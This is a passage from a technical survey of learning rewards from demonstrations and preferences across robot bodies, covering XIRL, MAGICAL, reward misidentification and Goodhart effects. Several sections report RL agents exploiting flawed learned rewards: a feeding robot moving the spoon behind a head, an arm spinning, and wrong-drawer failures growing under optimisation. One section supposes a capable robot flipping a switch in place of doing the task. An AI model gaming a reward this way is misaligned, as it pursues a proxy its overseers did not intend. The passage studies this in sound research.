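Actively choosing the dynamics helped most when some differed much more than others, because taking them in turn wasted demonstrations on redundant ones. The bottom two rows show that a reward learned from one dynamics transferred worse than a directly copied policy. In this test, the reward's supposed advantage appeared only when it was learned from several dynamics.

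In another test, the program chose among 100 small mazes with three possible goals. Active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with a warm-up, which the guarantee covers, caught up after about 60. The program often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no square within reach is worth more than another. Watching an expert who cannot reach the goal may therefore help to identify it.

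### What the theorems assume

These guarantees depend on a nearly optimal expert. Villin and colleagues show that an expert's mistakes add an error proportional to the reward lost through them, and that more demonstrations do not remove this error. The theory does not cover a flawless expert, because it relies on the expert sometimes making worse choices.

The theorems also assume that all bodies have the same states and actions, but in the block-pushing benchmark the gripper can open and close its arms and the sticks cannot.

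Sharing states matters even more, because it makes one expert's behaviour evidence about another's reward. If the state included a label for the body, and the reward could depend on that label in any way, the problem would split into a separate one-expert problem for each body, since a stick never turns into a gripper. Two experts would leave as much ambiguity as one, and neither would provide any information about a third body.

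Knowing which features make up the reward can compensate for much missing evidence. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. With 400 states and 20 actions, the reward has 8,000 entries, and the productivity fluctuations make it unidentifiable. But if the reward is known to be a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, only three weights are unknown, and two experts are enough to determine them exactly.

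A program that learns from pixels has no such list. It has to construct features such as "blocks in the zone" from the same videos from which it tries to infer the reward. If the blocks and the agent always approach the zone together, a neural network may represent both with a single feature, and no weight on that feature can then separate them.

The program could avoid choosing features by giving every possible image its own weight, as Villin and colleagues do for every combination of state and action in their small worlds. But images of a new body never occur in the demonstrations, so the demonstrations would not constrain the weights on those images. A reward learned from pixels can transfer only if the network treats images of different bodies as similar in the right respects, and these theorems do not guarantee that it will. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last hidden layer of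 a neural network as the features, but leave this to future work.

### Three candidate rewards and a lamp

Even if the program knows the right features, the choice of bodies determines which wrong rewards it can reject. Suppose three blocks lie in a row between a robot and the target zone. One robot extends a long arm and sweeps all the blocks into the zone in one pass. Another pushes them in with a wide plough, also in one pass. A third is a short stick that has to go back twice for the remaining blocks. No robot loses a block, and each stops at the zone when it has finished. The table compares the experts' behaviour with three candidate rewards.

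| Candidate reward | Long arm | Wide plough | Short stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in zone | fits | fits | fits |
| Agent near zone | fits | fits | ruled out, because the expert leaves the zone twice |
| Long arm extended | fits | ruled out, because the expert acts purposefully although its score never changes | ruled out for the same reason |

The long arm alone rules out none of the three candidate rewards. Adding the plough rules out "long arm extended" but not "agent near zone", and ten more ploughs of different widths and colours wouldn't rule that out either. The long arm and the short stick together rule out both wrong rewards, so two well-chosen bodies can eliminate more candidates than a dozen similar ones.

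The short stick's evidence against "agent near zone" comes from the middle of the run. Every robot is beside the zone in the final frames, so a program that compared only those frames could not reject this proxy. A robot too weak to move any block would also help rule it out, much as the unsolvable mazes did, because an expert controlling that robot would have no reason to approach the zone.

Now suppose a lamp hangs over the zone and a sensor makes it brighter for every block inside. A switch high on the wall also turns the lamp to full brightness, but none of the robots can reach it. "Lamp brightness" is a fourth candidate reward. In every situation these robots can bring about, the brightness matches the number of blocks in the zone. Every policy therefore earns the same total under either reward, so the best policies and the demonstrations are also the same. Adding more robots that cannot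 reach the switch provides no evidence against the lamp reward.

A taller robot trained on "lamp brightness" could flip the switch and ignore the blocks. The two rewards differ only in situations that none of the earlier robots could reach, so the difference lies outside their joint identifiable subspace. More demonstrations cannot reduce this kind of error. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because a system more capable than its demonstrators can reach situations that none of them could.

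If the tall robot had been among the experts, it would have left the switch alone and delivered the blocks, which would have exposed the proxy. The experimenters could also keep the same bodies and disconnect the sensor, just as they could move the coin in a video game away from its usual place.

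## An unseen body learns to sweep blocks

Disconnecting a sensor or moving a coin changes the world but not the robot. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) uses such changes to test whether a program that imitates people learns what they were trying to do. Researchers had mostly tested imitation programs in the same setting as the demonstrations. Exceptions such as Fu and colleagues' disabled ant had goals like "run forwards", which there are few ways to misunderstand.

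### Demonstrations in one world, tests in another

MAGICAL's eight tasks take place in a square arena containing a robot with a gripper, movable blocks in four colours and four shapes, and coloured goal regions on the floor. In MatchRegions, for example, the robot must push every block of the goal region's colour into the region and leave the other blocks outside.

People demonstrate each task from a single starting arrangement, the demonstration variant. The imitating program then faces up to seven test variants:

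- Jitter shifts the robot and all objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- Layout places them at random.
- Colour recolours the objects.
- Shape gives the blocks new shapes.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, along with their colours, shapes and positions.
- Dynamics slightly alters friction and motor strength.
- All combines every change that suits the task.

The score runs from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect performance.

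The researchers chose starting arrangements from which a human observer could work out the goal, and omitted tests where the goal would remain ambiguous. In MoveToCorner, the robot pushes a block from the bottom right corner to the top left. If the block started somewhere else, "the top left corner" and "the opposite side" could be different places, and the demonstrations don't show which is the goal. MoveToCorner therefore has no Layout variant.

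In each run, the program learned from 10 demonstrations. The table gives average scores over all tasks, with five runs per method and task. Augmentation means training on randomly shifted, rotated, recoloured and noisy copies of the images.

| Method | Demonstration | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Behaviour cloning, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
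| Behaviour cloning, all tasks at once | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GAIL, all tasks at once | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The averages don't show that imitation was nearly perfect in some cases. On MatchRegions, GAIL scored 0.94 in the demonstration variant and 0.93 with new shapes, but 0.31 with new colours and 0.21 with a new layout. In another task, the robot often drove in nearly the same forward arc wherever it started.

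Augmentation raised behaviour cloning's Jitter score from 0.37 to 0.56, but its Layout score only from 0.12 to 0.14. Training on all the tasks at once did not improve the Layout score and lowered the Colour score. Toyer and colleagues conclude that the standard remedies for overfitting produce "narrow perceptual invariances" but not transfer to settings that require substantially different behaviour. They contrast this with 14-month-old infants, who can copy what an adult did with an object even when its colour or shape changes.

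In the simplest task, where the robot only has to drive into a goal region, GAIL's scores depended heavily on the camera view. With a view centred on the robot, it scored 0.71 when the layout changed and 0.40 when the region's colour changed. With a fixed overhead view, it scored 0.08 and 0.95 on the same two tests. The agent seems to have learned to drive to a particular place with the overhead view and to a particular colour with the robot-centred view.

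However, the overhead agent often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner. It did not drive competently to the wrong place. By Shah and colleagues' standard, this behaviour is closer to a loss of capability than to goal misgeneralization, and MAGICAL's score does not separate the two. Behaviour cloning and GAIL produce policies, which can fail in a new setting because the agent lacks the skill. An agent that trains afresh on a learned reward can learn the skill, so its successes and failures are better evidence about the reward.

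### Four bodies and one task

X-MAGICAL, the block-pushing benchmark of Zakka and colleagues, extends MAGICAL by changing the robot instead of its surroundings. At the start of each episode, the three blocks lie in a row with random gaps between them. The target zone is always at the top of the arena and the agent always starts below the blocks. Zakka and colleagues collected 1,000 successful demonstrations for each of the four bodies and ran four experiments, each with a different body held out.

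Their method, XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning), has two stages. First, a neural network called an encoder learns from the videos to summarise each picture as a list of 32 numbers, its embedding. The researchers then freeze the encoder and use a fixed formula to turn embeddings into rewards.

Whether XIRL's reward transfers depends on what the encoder learns. Despite its name, XIRL does not search for a reward under which the demonstrators act optimally. It uses neither their policies nor their dynamics, so the theorems about learning from two experts do not apply.

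### Matching frames there and back

The encoder learns by temporal cycle-consistency. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) introduced this technique to align videos of the same action, such as people pouring drinks from different containers at different speeds. It doesn't need labels for matching frames.

The method matches a frame from one video to the frame with the most similar embedding in a second video, then matches that second frame to the most similar frame in the first video. If the second match is the original frame, that frame is cycle-consistent. Training adjusts the encoder to make as many frames as possible cycle-consistent.

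Jumping to the single nearest frame would not give the smooth error signal that neural networks need for training, so the method uses weighted averages. Write V_i^t for the embedding of frame t in video i. The first step gives each frame k of video j a weight, which is larger the closer its embedding is to V_i^t:

α_k = exp(−‖V_i^t − V_j^k‖²) / Σ_m exp(−‖V_i^t − V_j^m‖²)

The weighted average of video j's embeddings is the "soft nearest neighbour":

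Ṽ = Σ_k α_k V_j^k

The return journey weights the frames of video i by their closeness to Ṽ:

β_k = exp(−‖Ṽ − V_i^k‖²) / Σ_m exp(−‖Ṽ − V_i^m‖²)

The average frame number on return is μ = Σ_k β_k k, and the error is the squared distance from the starting frame:

L = (μ − t)²

Training reduces the average of this error over many frames and pairs of videos. Dwibedi and colleagues' original version also penalised return journeys that were spread over many frames.

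Suppose each embedding is a single number. The long stick's video has three frames with embeddings 0, 2 and 4, and the short stick's has five, with embeddings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. For the long stick's first frame, the soft nearest neighbour in the short stick's video is about 0.29. Matching that value back to the long stick's video gives an average frame of 1.06, so the error is 0.003. If the encoder gave every picture the same embedding, the average would be frame 2, the middle of the video, and the error would be 1.

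An encoder that registered only which body was on screen would fail in the same way, because it would encode every frame of a video alike. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, say that the features that work are those that most of the videos share and that appear in a consistent order. In block-pushing videos, the number of blocks in the zone is such a feature.

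Zakka and colleagues call the resulting embeddings "embodiment-invariant", but the error formula does not force the encoder to discard information about the body. If each embedding had a second number, always 5 for the long stick and 9 for the short stick, every squared distance between the two videos would grow by 16. This would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction for α by the same factor, which cancels. The same would happen on the return journey, so the error would not change. A constant label like this would also do little harm to the reward, since it would lower every state's score equally for a given body. Information about the body that changes as the agent moves could do more harm.

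### Distance to the goal as a reward

To define the goal, XIRL averages the embeddings of the last frames of all N training videos. If φ is the encoder and v_n is the last frame of video n, the goal embedding is

g = (1/N) Σ_n φ(v_n)

The reward for a state s is then

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where κ is a scaling constant, the average distance from the videos' first frames to g.

For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers and three videos end at (9, 1), (10, 3) and (11, 2). Their mean, g, is (10, 2). If the first frames are on average 10 away from g, κ is 10. The table gives rewards for invented embeddings of a short stick doing the task.

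| Situation | Embedding | Squared distance to g | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks delivered | (0, 2) | 100 | −10 |
| One block delivered | (4, 2) | 36 | −3.6 |
| One delivered, stick going back for another | (5, 2) | 25 | −2.5 |
| Two blocks delivered | (7, 2) | 9 | −0.9 |
| Three blocks delivered | (10, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The reward rises in the third row even though no further block has reached the zone, because the short stick normally goes back for more. Mattson and colleagues observed this in a successful run, where XIRL's reward kept encouraging the agent while it moved away from the zone to collect more blocks. Every score is negative until the picture matches g, so an agent loses less by finishing early.

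Like AIRL's transferable reward, this reward depends only on the state, but here the state is an image that includes the agent. If the image of the gripper beside three delivered blocks had the embedding (10, 5), it would receive a reward of −0.9, the same as the image of the short stick with only two. The formula allows this, so only an experiment can show whether the encoder handles an unfamiliar body sensibly.

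### Results on the held-out bodies

Each held-out body learned with soft actor-critic, a standard RL algorithm. Its policy received the positions of the agent and the blocks as numbers, along with each block's distance from the agent and from the zone. Only the reward came from images. The policy therefore did not have to learn to interpret images, and the experiment compared rewards.

Zakka and colleagues compared XIRL with three other ways of learning a reward from the same videos:

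- A time-contrastive network (TCN) learns to give similar embeddings to neighbouring frames of a video and different embeddings to frames further apart. It never compares one video with another. Its reward was also the negative distance to an average goal embedding.
- LIFS, short for "learning invariant feature spaces", gives similar embeddings to matching frames from different bodies. It matches them by time, on the assumption that all bodies work at the same rate.
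- A goal classifier learns to tell final frames from earlier ones, and its estimated probability that a frame is final serves as the reward.

The researchers report that XIRL generalised to new bodies significantly better than all three. They present the results as learning curves and do not list final scores. The curves are averaged over five training runs with different random seeds and 50 test episodes per evaluation. They trained the long stick for 75,000 steps, the medium stick for 225,000, and the short stick and gripper for 500,000 each.

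LIFS's assumption is clearly false here, since the gripper is much slower than the long stick. TCN does not make that assumption, but its only mechanism for bringing different bodies' embeddings together is a shared encoder. The comparison therefore supports aligning videos by content instead of by elapsed time.

Some of the four held-out bodies provide stronger evidence about the goal than others. The long stick starts below the blocks and the zone is above them, so a long stick rewarded merely for approaching the zone might sweep up the blocks on the way. Zakka and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they tried a reward based on a network trained on ordinary photographs and not on the block-pushing videos. The reward worked much better with the long stick than with the medium stick, where it performed poorly. The short stick and the gripper often have to go back for more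 blocks, so success with them is harder to achieve by accident.

XIRL's reward also trained agents at least as quickly as the true reward did, on both familiar and held-out bodies. Mattson and colleagues repeated the test with the medium stick held out, using 200 successful demonstrations for each of the other bodies. Averaged over five seeds, XIRL's reward outperformed the true reward.

The true reward is 0 until a block enters the zone, so a beginner gets no guidance until it succeeds by luck, while XIRL's reward improves gradually from the start. XIRL's reward can therefore be easier to learn from, but it can't capture the goal better than the true reward, which defines the goal. The benchmark measures both whether a reward points to the right goal and whether an agent can easily learn from it. The goal classifier, for example, could recognise finished work perfectly well but still score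 low because it gives almost the same reward to everything else.

### From human hands to a simulated arm

Zakka and colleagues also tried a much larger change of body, from people to a robot arm. They used videos of people pushing objects across a table and a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a puck to a target, both from *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020). The task's own reward is 1 if the puck is within three centimetres of the target and 0 otherwise. Zakka and colleagues trained an encoder on the human videos alone and used it to reward a simulated Sawyer, an industrial robot arm. The arm learned from fewer attempts than with the task's own reward alone or with Schmeckpeper and colleagues' method, RLV.

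The comparison with RLV is rough because Zakka and colleagues copied RLV's results from the earlier paper, which used a different implementation of the RL algorithm. They also present XIRL as an improvement because it does not need people to pair up matching human and robot frames, but none of the RLV experiments used such pairs either. Schmeckpeper and colleagues had believed they did because of a bug, and have since corrected their paper.

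It is unclear whether the arm learned from the human videos alone. Zakka and colleagues say that their general method does not use the environment's reward to train the policy, though they mention that the learned reward can be combined with it. Kumar and colleagues, however, count XIRL among the methods that use the environment's reward as additional supervision. If the arm received both rewards, the experiment shows that human videos can speed up learning, but not that they were enough to define the task.

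For a harder visual test, Zakka and colleagues filmed 93 demonstrations of moving five pens into one cup and then into another. The nine bodies included bare hands, tweezers, kitchen tongs and a pair of costume lobster claws. In one plotted example, a hand that left the pens in the first cup ended with about half the reward of one that moved them to the second. This is encouraging because the training videos contained no failures. But no body was held out from the encoder's training, and the researchers did not use this reward to train a robot.

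### A new body in a repainted world

Kumar and colleagues trained reward programs on videos of three bodies in the original X-MAGICAL world, then trained the fourth body in a version with randomised visual appearance. With XIRL's reward, the gripper's success rate was 0.35 and the long stick's was 0.56. The sweeping task was the same, so part of what XIRL had learned must have depended on how the original world looked.

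Their own method, GraphIRL, reached 0.58 and 0.99. It also uses temporal cycle-consistency and a goal-distance reward, but it replaces each picture with a set of boxes around the objects and the distances between them. Changing the scene's colours or textures leaves the boxes unchanged. As with AIRL, much of the improvement comes from what the designers hid from the reward. They chose in advance to represent objects and their positions but not colours or textures, which suits sweeping but would make a task like MatchRegions impossible.

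The gap was wider when both programs learned from videos of people and the researchers ran the resulting policies on a real robot arm. The table gives success rates over 15 trials.

| Task | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Push a cube to a target | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Put a peg in a box | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Kumar and colleagues also plotted the rewards during a failed push in which the box never moved towards its target. XIRL's reward indicated progress, but GraphIRL's did not. A single example cannot establish what XIRL had learned, but this is the error to expect from a reward that responds to the arm's position as well as the box's.

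In the later *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025), a reward learned from videos of one robot arm gave informative scores to a video of a different arm taking an umbrella out of a stand. The method of Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, does not need alignment. It translates pictures of the new agent into the style of the expert's videos, and the reward is the probability that a video-prediction model assigns to the result. The method beat its rivals on most of 11 simulated tasks. In three of those 11, the learner had a thicker body than the expert. The translator needs footage of the new body moving at random, so that body is not entirely unseen. The reward also explicitly measures resemblance to the expert's videos, so it depends on those videos showing the right thing.

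### The goal comes in with the videos

XIRL never receives the true reward, but every stage of making its training videos depended on that reward. Zakka and colleagues trained each body on the true reward, recorded the results and discarded any failures. XIRL could therefore rely on every video showing the same task and ending with it completed.

Reversing the videos would show how much the reward depends on this assumption. A frame that cycles back to itself in a forward video also does so in the reversed one, so the cycle-consistency error would be the same and the encoder could be too. Only g would have to change. It would become the average embedding of the opening scenes, where the blocks are outside the zone, and a new agent could collect nearly the maximum reward by staying where it was. The encoder can learn the order of the stages from the videos, but the people who chose and cut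 them determine which end of the sequence is the goal.

This makes XIRL a weaker test of goal identification than it first appears. The program had to find a measure of similarity that would sensibly rank pictures of an unfamiliar body by how close they were to a known ending. It did not have to infer the demonstrators' goal from everything they did. The result is still an achievement, since simpler measures did much worse.

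The held-out results rule out some proxies. Suppose each video had a progress bar along the bottom. An encoder that used only the bar would match frames almost perfectly across bodies, but the reward would rise at the same rate whatever the held-out agent did, so it would not encourage the agent to push anything. The agent's actual success rules out such a reward, along with any reward that depends on a shape or movement the new body lacks.

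A reward based on other cues would also have passed the test, because those cues accompany success for all four bodies. One is the presence of blocks at the zone's usual location, and another might be an empty lower half of the arena. All the demonstrators pursued the same goal in the same arena, so no video or test separated these cues from the goal. Kumar and colleagues' repainted world also kept the zone in the same place.

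MAGICAL's Layout variant moves the goal zone, which the XIRL experiment does not do. Experimenters could train XIRL on three bodies with the zone at the top, then train the fourth body with the zone elsewhere and see where it pushes the blocks.

The choice of videos also matters in practice. When Mattson and colleagues mixed partly failed attempts into the training videos, an agent trained on XIRL's reward could not get any block close to the zone.

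## When some of the demonstrations fail

People who demonstrate a task for a robot sometimes fail, so Mattson and colleagues reran the block task with videos of mixed quality. Failed attempts also help test which goal a program has learned. A video that ends without success is a proxy-distinguishing situation, because it can separate a reward that responds to late frames from one that responds to delivered blocks.

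### The same task with worse videos

Mattson and colleagues trained an agent in each body on the true reward, then gradually made its actions more random. They collected 600 runs per body, 200 for training and 400 for testing, with equal numbers of runs for each count of blocks delivered. Most of the videos therefore ended with at least one block outside the zone. The training videos showed the long stick, the short stick and the gripper. The medium stick was held out, and an agent with that body trained on each learned reward for 250,000 steps. The results are averages over five random seeds.

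XIRL depends on successful endings in two ways. Its encoder aligns videos that are supposed to pass through the same stages, and its goal embedding is the average of their last frames. Mattson and colleagues removed the second dependence by computing the goal from a separate set of pictures of the finished task. The medium stick still failed, which suggests the encoder is the problem. A shortage of videos does not explain the failure, because when XIRL was trained on 200 successful videos per body, the medium stick learned to deliver all three blocks quickly and consistently.

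### Three ways to use human judgments

The researchers then tried three methods that tell the program something about how good each video is.

Cross-embodiment reinforcement learning from human feedback (X-RLHF) uses comparisons. A labeller sees two videos, possibly of different bodies, and picks the better one. A neural network gives every frame a reward, and R(v) is the total for video v. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, turns the totals into a probability that the labeller prefers video i to video j:

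P(i preferred to j) = exp R(vᵢ) / (exp R(vᵢ) + exp R(vⱼ))

Two demonstrations with equal reward totals are each preferred with probability ½, and a lead of 2 raises the probability to 0.88 for the one ahead. Training adjusts the network to make the labeller's actual choices more probable. It took 5,000 comparisons and no pictures of the goal. Mattson and colleagues also tried learning XIRL's distance to the goal from the same kind of comparisons, but this made almost no difference. The encoder can shift all its embeddings to fit any goal point, so the goal adds no information.

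XTriplets trains an encoder on rankings of three videos, pulling the embeddings of the best two together and pushing the worst away. The researchers trained the encoder for 4,000 rounds of 32 triplets, or 128,000 triplets counting repeats. They then froze it and used XIRL's goal-distance reward.

XIRL-Buckets needs only a rating for each video, about 600 in total. It sorts the videos into 18 groups of similar quality and applies cycle-consistency within each group. A failed run is then aligned only with runs that went about equally badly, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to represent its ending as a success.

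The researchers computed all of these judgments from the true reward rather than collecting them from people. For X-RLHF, the better video was the one with the higher average reward per step. Suppose one agent delivers two of three blocks by frame 20 of a 100-frame video and then stops. It earns a reward of ⅔ for 80% of the frames, so its average is 0.53. Another agent delivers all three at frame 60 and averages 0.40. The first video counts as better, though a person asked which agent did the job better would probably choose the second.

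### When the end of a video looks like success

Mattson and colleagues suggest that aligning the mixed videos trained XIRL's encoder to treat the end of any video as success. If the last frame of a failed run matches the last frame of a successful one, and that frame matches the first in return, the cycle-consistency error is low whatever the two frames show. The failed ending can then lie close to the goal embedding, even though every goal image shows a real success.

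The encoder processes one image at a time, so it would have to infer elapsed time from something visible in the image. One possible cue is that the blocks have moved out of their starting row, which clumsy pushing would cause whether or not any block reached the zone.

The evidence for this explanation is a plot of the rewards during a failed run. The reward from XIRL trained on mixed videos rose steeply, while the reward from XIRL trained on successful videos stayed low and nearly constant. That fits the explanation, but a single run cannot establish it. Comparing the rewards for early and final frames in all the failed test videos would be a better test.

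The same plot helps address the doubt that a reward for resembling a late frame could have passed the held-out-body test in the original XIRL experiment. The reward trained on successful runs did not rise merely because a failed run was nearing its end, so it seems to have captured more than how late a frame appears. Failed runs were useful for this check, though they were harmful when used as unlabelled training data.

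Robotics researchers now often make the time proxy explicit by labeling each frame of a successful demonstration with the fraction of the video that has elapsed and training a network to predict that number as task progress. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot learning by trial and error often stalls or loses progress, and that such a network may reward it anyway. For example, if a cup slips from the gripper and falls back onto the table, the robot is further from finishing the task even though more time has elapsed.

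They mark such events in real recordings and train the network to score the frames after the drop below the frames before it, so nobody has to decide how much progress was lost. A successful recording played in reverse also shows progress being lost, but it contains none of the states that occur only in real failures. In simulation, adding these comparisons to the time labels improved the resulting policies more than adding preferences between whole videos, which do not show when a run went wrong.

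### Rewards that rank well and train badly

Mattson and colleagues used Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy to measure how well each reward ordered the 400 test videos of the medium stick. Kendall's tau is 1 if the learned and true rewards put the videos in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Pairwise accuracy is the share of the 79,800 pairs of videos that the learned reward orders correctly.

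| Method | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy | Medium stick after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos | 0.78 | 0.84 | delivered all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | 0.75 | no block close to the zone |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 0.76 | poor |
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 0.85 | good, but often left blocks behind |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 0.67 | poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 0.71 | slightly worse than X-RLHF |

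Reward models that ranked the test videos better did not always train better agents. This is clearest in the two versions of XIRL that learned from mixed videos. The version without buckets ranked the test videos better, with a tau of 0.61 against 0.52, but was useless for training, while the version with buckets taught the medium stick nearly as well as X-RLHF did. X-RLHF had the best scores in the table, but XIRL trained on successful demonstrations produced a better agent.

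The triplet method is harder to rank because Mattson and colleagues say in one passage that its agent performed about as well as the goal classifier's, and in another that it performed far better. They adapted the method from work that used a different measure of distance between videos, which may be why it did poorly here.

X-RLHF's agent had learned most of the task. The learned reward jumped whenever a block entered the zone, much like the true reward. But the agent pushed as many blocks as it could at once, and after two were in, the learned reward gave it little reason to fetch the third. The labels may have contributed, since they favoured early deliveries and could rank a quick two-block run above a slow complete one. An experimenter who checked only whether the agent pushed blocks into the zone would have missed the problem.

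The change of body probably did not cause the mismatch, because both rewards ranked videos of the new body, the medium stick, about as well as videos of the training bodies. X-RLHF's tau was between 0.79 and 0.81 for the three training bodies and 0.80 for the medium stick. Mixed-video XIRL's tau was 0.57 for the gripper and the short stick, 0.69 for the long stick and 0.61 for the medium stick.

The medium stick is an easy body to hold out because its length lies between those of two training sticks and it moves in the same way. The gripper has a different shape and an extra action, so holding it out would have tested the rewards on a body less like an average of the training bodies. Mattson and colleagues don't report training any other held-out body.

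### High accuracy and the wrong goal

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* had already found a gap between accuracy and training results without any change of body, which it calls reward misidentification. The researchers learned a reward for each of its three simulated tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task, again labelled using the true reward. The table compares agents trained on the learned rewards with agents trained on the true ones.

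| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

An agent can also fail because the RL algorithm did not find the behaviour that the reward favours. To check for this, the researchers scored both agents with the learned reward. The failing agent scored higher than the successful one in all three tasks, so the fault lay in the learned reward rather than the RL algorithm. In the feeding task, the failing agent scored 277 and the successful one 124 under the learned reward, compared with −27 and 129 under the true reward.

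In nearly all the training runs for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, not the distance between them. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training runs.

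Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching agent, much as hiding actions helped AIRL. It did not help with feeding, because the feeding reward misused an input that it needed. Greater accuracy did not always help either, since some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In one comparison, noisy labels produced a reward that was closer to the true one on the training data but further from it on the states the agent went on to visit.

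Scoring both agents with the learned reward would also help interpret the block-pushing results. If the reward that XIRL learned from mixed videos is higher for its own failing agent than for one that delivered three blocks, XIRL learned a wrong goal.

### How a rare error becomes common

Mattson and colleagues note that a reward can correlate strongly with the true one and still misjudge a small but critical set of states. Suppose a reward ranks 396 of the 400 test videos perfectly but greatly overrates a strange position that appears in the other four. Those four videos appear in only 1,590 of the 79,800 pairs, so the accuracy is at least 98%. But an agent trained on this reward is rewarded for finding the strange position and staying there, so it can spend most of its time in a position that appeared in only 1% of the test videos.

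Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this effect with labels from real people. Their simulated arm starts from a policy that copies successful demonstrations. At each step, it generates 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, scores them with a learned reward and acts on a weighted average. The harder the search, the more weight goes to the top-scoring plans. They prove that

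|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ σₑ s

where Δ is the true gain from favouring some plans over others, Δ̂ is the gain according to the learned reward, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the plans. The factor s measures how far the search departs from equal weights. It is 0 when all plans count equally and about 16 when the robot picks the single best of 256. The same errors can therefore be harmless under gentle search and ruinous under hard search.

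One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of the arm trying to open a drawer, without knowing their true scores. The resulting reward agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons, the highest of any reward in the study. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search, but never with hard search. In one recorded hard-search run, it pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The copied policy on its own opened the drawer every time.

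The labeller could not choose a winner in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers put all 300 in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out the 55 close pairs and kept the rest in their true order, it never opened the drawer. A planner choosing among 256 similar plans needs the fine distinctions that people find hard to make, and a test on clearly different clips does not measure whether a reward makes them. For instance, a reward learned from 500 synthetic labels was right on 88% of test comparisons, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of 0.07 with the true ones. The problem did not affect every task, and hard search improved the results when the arm had to open a window.

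A rare error can even become more common while the success rate is rising. In the main experiment of *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one. A reward model trained on many robots scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved nothing and were easy to recognise.

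Luo and colleagues explain what happens next with a formula for training that keeps the policy close to its starting point. If p(c) is the share of runs with outcome c, and 1/β is the strength of optimisation, then at the start

d log p(c) / d(1/β) = E[r | c] − E[r]

An outcome becomes more common during training if its average reward exceeds the average over all runs. The overall average was 0.32, while successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so both should grow at similar rates. After training, success had risen by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's true completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot arm, policies trained on the learned reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

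A rising success rate on a held-out body would therefore not show that the reward had identified the goal. The experimenters would also have to record what that body did in its failed runs and whether any kind of failure had become more common.

### Better evidence about the goal

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask labellers to give a reason for each preference. In their test, a simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for the picking task, the larger cube is always red, so "larger" and "red" explain every preference equally well. With camera images as input, a reward model trained on preferences without reasons was right in 83% of comparisons with the original colours and 17% after the colours were swapped. Because 17% is far below chance, the model had mostly learned to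 prefer the red cube.

The new method converts the reason, "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space of embeddings. It then trains the reward so that only differences along that direction account for the preference. After training on four tasks together, the reward was 96% accurate on picking with swapped colours, compared with 53% for a reward trained on the same tasks without reasons. In a version of the two-task experiment that used object positions instead of images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on picking from 54% to 78%. But the researchers generated the reasons automatically, and each one named the right feature. A person would have to know why they prefer a video and name the feature that matters.

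A different proposal is to collect more failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robot reward models predict rewards that are too high because their training data consist mostly of successes. In one of their examples, a robot knocks a lid into a bowl while its predicted reward keeps rising. The block-pushing results, where XIRL did best without failed videos, need not contradict this, because the final picture in that task shows nearly everything that matters, whereas a lid can end up in the right place after hitting the bowl. Tian and colleagues also want people to judge the failures, and the failures that made XIRL perform worse were unlabelled.

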